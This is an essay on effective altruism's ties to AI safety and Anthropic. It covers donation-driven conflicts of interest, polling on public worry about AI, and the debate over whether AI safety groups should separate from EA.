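The pledges give people who expect donations a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Each one-dollar rise in its share price adds about $1.3 billion to what the founders have promised. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, argues that money can distort oversight without anybody planning it. Effective altruists chose AI safety as a cause and joined AI companies, some of which became very valuable. The resulting wealth now flows through the movement's own donation channels to groups that evaluate those companies.

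Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged part of the problem. Under the policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic, but he noted that its employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Some of those nonprofits already have rules about which donations they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from AI companies.

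Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", though a funder can have other reasons for turning a group down. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it controls a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors would help only if they reached their own conclusions. If Anthropic employees gave their money to Coefficient Giving to distribute, they would concentrate power further.

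Effective altruism's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, no longer stand to profit personally from Anthropic. They moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who will benefit from the shares. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz said that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

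Williams thinks the movement is too close to the industry to stop it. Another of his essays, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), describes effective altruists as highly influential in both AI safety organisations and AI companies, especially Anthropic. He published the first essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which has received millions from Open Philanthropy. So EA money has not prevented the center from publishing attacks on the movement.

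It also hasn't kept AI safety researchers loyal to Anthropic. On the day of the market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems autonomously building more powerful ones, and Coxon spoke to them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the Center for AI Safety and Encode, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. The list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, a weaker commitment to stop if it can't show that its models are safe enough, and a draft federal law that would override many state laws.

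*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's long reply. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled the draft law better, and defended the change to its safety commitments as necessary for flexibility. He also listed steps that had cost the company money, such as supporting a California safety law, delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He mainly argued that a leading company can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that safety is compatible with success, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

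The reply shows that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not that it would give up its position at the front of AI development. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The protests are strong evidence against the claim that everyone with EA ties protects the company, but weaker evidence against Williams's argument, because protesters can be independent while the best-funded research groups remain cautious. His case would be stronger if groups that expected Anthropic money softened their evaluations, and weaker if they kept publishing results that hurt the company.

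The Amodeis decline the effective altruist label, and Amanda Askell calls effective altruism "not a theme of the organization", but Anthropic can have a conflict of interest whatever its leaders call themselves.

### Three inferences from a tie

People draw three different conclusions from ties like these, and only one of them follows from the ties alone.

A claim isn't false just because effective altruists believe it. People who warn of a danger may hope to gain from the warning, but it should still be checked. Sacks can't show that AI is safe by listing who funds the people who call it dangerous, and Torres can't show that Anthropic's safety research is bad by pointing out that an effective altruist did it.

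When a source has an interest in a claim, we should check the claim more carefully, and we can estimate how much the interest matters. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an independent evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If an evaluator that hopes for donations from the company's staff also passes 95% of safe models but passes 60% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the chance to only about 61%. These figures are invented, but they show why METR's refusal of company money makes its approval stronger evidence.

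The same rule applies to Palantir executives and venture capitalists who say the warnings are exaggerated. It also means people who speak against their own interests, as Coxon did when he gave up his shares, deserve more credit. An interest is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a test that others can repeat, and it matters much less once we have that evidence.

The claim that the public is worried about AI because of an organised campaign is empirical, and it could be true, since advertisers and political parties do change people's minds. But evidence that a campaign exists doesn't show that it caused the worry.

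### Why Americans worry about AI

Forlini cites a recent Politico poll which found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Effective altruists are a tiny fraction of the population, so most of these people must have formed the view without joining the movement, though they could have picked it up from groups the movement funds.

Older polls make it unlikely that the campaign created the worry. In 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could threaten the human race's existence. The figure had risen to 55% by January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. These polls asked different questions from Politico's, so the three figures don't form a precise trend. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had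 come out in 2014, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had repeated similar warnings, so ideas from Bostrom's circle may already have reached some of the people polled in 2015. But *The Terminator* had reached far more of them without any philanthropic funding.

The administration's campaign against effective altruists doesn't seem to have changed many minds so far. Forlini notes that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the campaign began. That may be because AI agents kept breaking into real companies' systems, which would worry people whoever publicised it.

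*Pacing the Frontier* is useful evidence because its signers know the technology well and many of them own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. It doesn't show how many of them are effective altruists, and Anthropic probably employs quite a few. The help from Guidelight and Encode doesn't make the signatures less sincere, since almost every open letter has an organiser. Asking the signers when and why they first became worried would show how much effective altruism had influenced them.

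Some of the most prominent scientists alarmed about AI did not come to the subject through effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, spent his career in universities and at Google. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and said that the progress of language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, also became alarmed after a long academic career, though his safety institute has since taken money from Open Philanthropy. In 1951, nearly sixty years before Giving What We Can was founded, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

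The largest survey of AI researchers also found widespread concern. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts has received EA funding, which is a reason to examine the wording and the 15% response rate. But the respondents were mostly mainstream researchers, and a funder can't easily make thousands of them concerned about AI.

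Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues instead that the AI industry itself imposed the story of machines destroying humanity. Companies can benefit from this story, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and worth investing in. But the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft are promoting a more cheerful story, and Trump's advisers plainly think the frightening one is bad for business.

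Money from effective altruists probably explains more about which bills reach Congress than about why voters are worried, because drafting a law takes lawyers, whom ordinary voters don't have. To measure the campaign's effect on opinion, researchers could show its advertisements to some people and not others, then ask both groups about AI a month later. They would also need to know how many Americans had seen the advertisements.

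## Whether AI safety should separate from effective altruism

American officials now try to discredit warnings about AI by calling them effective altruism (EA). Members of the EA and AI safety communities began asking three years ago whether AI safety needed its own movement. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, drew rough Venn diagrams of how EA overlapped with its main causes before and after AI safety's recent growth. He thought EA and AI safety should now grow in different directions, though he called this rough speculation. AI safety would expand among machine learning researchers, and EA would expand in several other causes and as a movement for people who want to compare causes.

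Barnes pointed readers to a firmer proposal that William MacAskill had made that summer. MacAskill was replying to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), in which a former president of Columbia University's EA group explained why they had quit. Three months after getting involved, the president had flown to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone at the retreat said AI safety was the most important problem, and the president came home believing it. They later decided they had been "duped" and had gone on to treat newcomers badly. When two beginners with no background in AI chose it as the most pressing problem, the president steered them towards conferences and advanced courses, but didn't follow up with the three who had chosen climate change or global health.

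MacAskill answered that he had felt social pressure too. He wrote that local groups can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He believed AI safety was now big enough to have "its own movement, separate from EA", and feared that otherwise it would "end up eating EA". He wanted EA to survive in case AI progress slowed, the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong, or AI attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected.

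His model was global health and animal welfare, which had their own movements before EA existed. A nurse can spend her career fighting malaria at a health ministry without meeting an effective altruist. In the comments on Barnes's post, one reader compared the $400 million that effective altruists spent on global health in 2021 with the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health, a ratio of about 0.6%. By contrast, AI safety had developed largely among effective altruists and rationalists, so a researcher who fell out with them in 2023 had far fewer alternatives. Another reader compared EA to a university, where people find out what they want to do and then leave to do it.

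A separate movement would not end the social pressure that started the discussion. Students who joined an AI safety group would at least know what it was recruiting them for, but they would meet even fewer people who thought another problem mattered more. One of MacAskill's readers raised this worry about separate conferences. Another objected that many people work on AI safety because of EA's principles, and that EA should take credit for noticing the problem early.

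An organisation could also follow MacAskill's advice only nominally, by no longer calling itself EA while keeping the same donors, hiring from the same circle and teaching the same ideas. Changes in name, funding, staff and ideas can happen at different speeds, and the arguments for separation mostly concern only one or two of them.

### Reasons to separate

One reason to separate them is to attract experts whom the EA label puts off. In 2023, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with groups, wrote two posts on which kind of student group to run. They discussed the question again that year on a conference panel, *Community building in effective altruism*.

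Jeyapragasan, who had run an EA group at Stanford before helping to set up an AI safety group at MIT, reported from his own observation, without figures, that graduate students and professors had engaged much more with AI safety groups than with EA ones. He also said that MIT's AI safety programmes had received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes after similar publicity. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or done significant research took part in the AI safety programmes, and very few in the EA ones. *AI safety university groups* similarly reported that AI safety reading groups could attract dozens of people, many of whom an EA group would not have reached.

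The claim is plausible, since a professor of computer science has more to offer a seminar on neural networks than a discussion of how to do good. But the evidence comes from an unusual year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed, so AI safety groups would have looked more attractive than EA groups whatever either did. McCurdy pointed out in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, well funded, run by talented organisers, and based at top universities. A better test would be to count the professors and graduate students who attend each kind of group at ordinary universities.

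Separation might also protect other causes. One of Barnes's readers had talked to global health workers at EA conferences who were no longer sure they belonged there. Another had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending, and learned that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health. That was enough for this reader, but 5% might not have been. Commenting on a 2026 essay by Matt Reardon, who has worked as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a researcher outside AI wrote that people like them gained less from the community, both professionally and socially, than in 2022. Someone replied with evidence that funding for other causes was growing, including a jobs board on which only 10 of 148 recent vacancies were explicitly about AI safety. Both can be right, because funding for a cause can grow even as the community becomes less useful to people who work on it.

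The two communities can also damage each other's reputations. The FTX scandal embarrassed AI safety researchers who had never met Sam Bankman-Fried, and people who joined EA to fund bednets are now embarrassed by predictions of human extinction. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that the public knows the movement for saying AI will kill everyone, which many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe. Brian Berkey, a philosopher who has defended EA against its socialist critics, told 34th Street Magazine in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* that he feared the movement would shrink to "a narrow circle" of people preoccupied with AI.

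A new name gives limited protection. Neither Guidelight nor Encode has "effective altruism" in its name, but the Stanford Review still linked them to the movement through their staff and donors. Opponents can present such a link as a secret if the organisation has played it down. Disclosing the funding and then arguing about the policy is probably safer.

The last reason is political. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* distinguishes the politics that AI safety can't avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as views on immigration or housing, which make the movement less credible to people who disagree with them. EA brings several extra causes with it. A cattle farmer's representative in Congress might vote to license AI developers, but not alongside a movement that wants to end factory farming. Broad coalitions are possible. In October 2025 the Future of Life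 Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

### What effective altruists fear losing

Arden Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' web programme, made the most direct case for keeping the two together in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). She was giving her own view, though it guides her team's work. Her argument has three steps:

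1. Nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI go well, so the people working on it must be able to rethink their plans as things change.
2. Advanced AI will raise new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights and whether an American victory in the AI race would be good for the world. Money, power and fashion will push people towards convenient answers, and an explicitly moral community can help them to resist.
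3. EA is at least fairly good at encouraging both flexibility and moral seriousness, and no existing alternative is clearly better.

Koehler thought the rationalists were flexible but more interested in reasoning well than in doing good. She found the professional AI safety community too focused on practical work, on the United States and on human interests to ask some of the hardest questions. She accepted that a new movement might in principle be better than EA, but expected it to take too long and probably fail.

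The first two steps are convincing, but the third is doubtful. One reader replied that EA's work on AI had become "a talent program for Anthropic", because people who were supposedly free to rethink everything kept deciding to work for AI companies. Another reader had found the opposite, and guessed that effective altruists made up more than 80% of the staff on the least glamorous safety projects but under a quarter of some company safety teams. Both are impressions from people with different acquaintances. To find out whether EA makes people more flexible, researchers could follow a few hundred newcomers from both communities for five years and record who changed their minds about what to work on.

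The Centre for Effective Altruism's staff have mostly argued for having both effective altruism groups and AI safety groups. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) wrote that some talented people join effective altruism groups because they want to know how to do the most good, and would never have joined a club about AI. He added that if the danger from AI turned out differently from what effective altruists expect, the world would still have a network of people ready to work on something else. But he thought work on the most pressing problems might go better if effective altruists were a large minority of the people doing it rather than an overwhelming majority. He suggested that they trust one another too readily and don't take outsiders' ideas seriously enough.

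McCurdy worried that the new AI safety groups would replace EA groups. EA groups had earlier crowded out nearly all the separate university groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. She hoped that the leading universities for AI would have both an AI safety group and an EA group, where students could compare problems before choosing one. Zachary Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, took the same position on the movement as a whole in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), writing that "EA is not AI safety".

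In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill reported that AI safety had its own institutions and that some people working on it regarded EA as a "legacy movement". He rejected that view, but he also didn't want EA to return to focusing on poverty and animals. He wanted it to take on problems of advanced AI that safety researchers mostly don't work on, including AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion, the character of AI systems and how space is governed. A technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year, including shares, but hardly anyone was training people to work on these other problems.

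He applied this to students. If a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs three years to become useful, a student recruited in 2025 starts contributing to AI safety in 2028 at the earliest. That may be too late if AI advances quickly. If it advances slowly, questions about power and rights become relatively more important. He therefore thought it was probably a mistake for AI safety groups to replace EA groups to the extent they had, though he conceded that AI safety groups were benefiting from a boom that an EA group would miss.

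MacAskill's two proposals are compatible, but the second works against one purpose of the first. In 2023 he wanted AI safety to separate from EA, partly so that "AI" would not be EA's answer to everything. In 2025 he suggested that perhaps half of EA's online debate should be about the transition to a world with advanced AI. A malaria researcher who feels out of place at a conference about alignment is unlikely to feel more at home at one about space governance. One reader, Nick Laing, objected that MacAskill was judging EA by its new ideas when much of its good comes from thousands of people carrying out old ones. MacAskill replied that movements often get stuck on their early priorities, and that doing a lot of good isn't the same as doing the most.

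Reardon is more concerned about motives. In *The soul of EA is in trouble* he describes a lightly fictionalised retreat of a local group that had dropped the EA name. Only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when he would once have expected about 70%, and a talk on earning money to give away met with polite puzzlement. He also criticises an introductory AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot, whose summary of the risks covered copyright and discrimination before any catastrophe. He had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction. He fears that organisations will tone down their aims to gain influence and then forget what they wanted it for. He later called trying to build a professional "field" without the ideology a worthwhile experiment, so his objection is to relying on that approach alone.

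### How far the separation has gone

AI safety and EA have separated most in name. *AI Safety University Organizing* counted about 70 AI safety student groups worldwide, up from almost none a few years before, and noted that many had begun inside EA groups. Kairos now supports these groups through Pathfinder, a fellowship for student organisers, and in July 2026 it backed a new project to find students who could start more. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) reported that 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. Individuals have also dropped the EA name, a trend Reardon likened to a tidal wave. But the Centre for Effective Altruism revived Stanford's EA group in 2025 and found members more willing to use the label in public.

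The people in the two movements have separated less. Chin and Rodskog advertised for founders on the EA Forum, and listed EA conferences among the places where students hear about Pathfinder. The University of Pennsylvania's EA club had no organisers by 2024, because they had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", according to 34th Street Magazine. A new student, Hazem Hassan, revived the club and then began to consider a career in AI safety. Yet Penn was still on Chin and Rodskog's list of universities without an AI safety group. The 2024 surveys found differences between alignment researchers and other effective altruists, but nobody has published comparable figures for the students now joining.

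Outside AI companies, funding is where AI safety has separated least from EA. Coefficient Giving still supplies much of the money, and has paid for fellowships that introduce teenagers to the subject. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research with other partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The fund was about a seventeenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and training that year. An AI safety group that calls itself independent of EA may therefore still depend on one EA-linked funder to pay its staff.

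Ideas move in both directions between effective altruism (EA) and AI safety. Forethought used to pay doctoral students from many fields to study how to prioritize the world's problems, and now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI. Some campaigners have left EA because they think it is too friendly to AI companies. One reader of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* stopped identifying as an EA after concluding that most of EA's money and influence supported a race to build superintelligence "safely".

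The campaign group ControlAI shows how little EA philosophy such work needs. It warns the public about the risk of extinction through advertisements, and contacts politicians by cold email to brief them on the same risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign for binding regulation. Lawmakers can support the campaign out of concern for their constituents, without holding a view on global health, animal welfare or the far future. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were writing about the danger ControlAI describes before effective altruism had a name.
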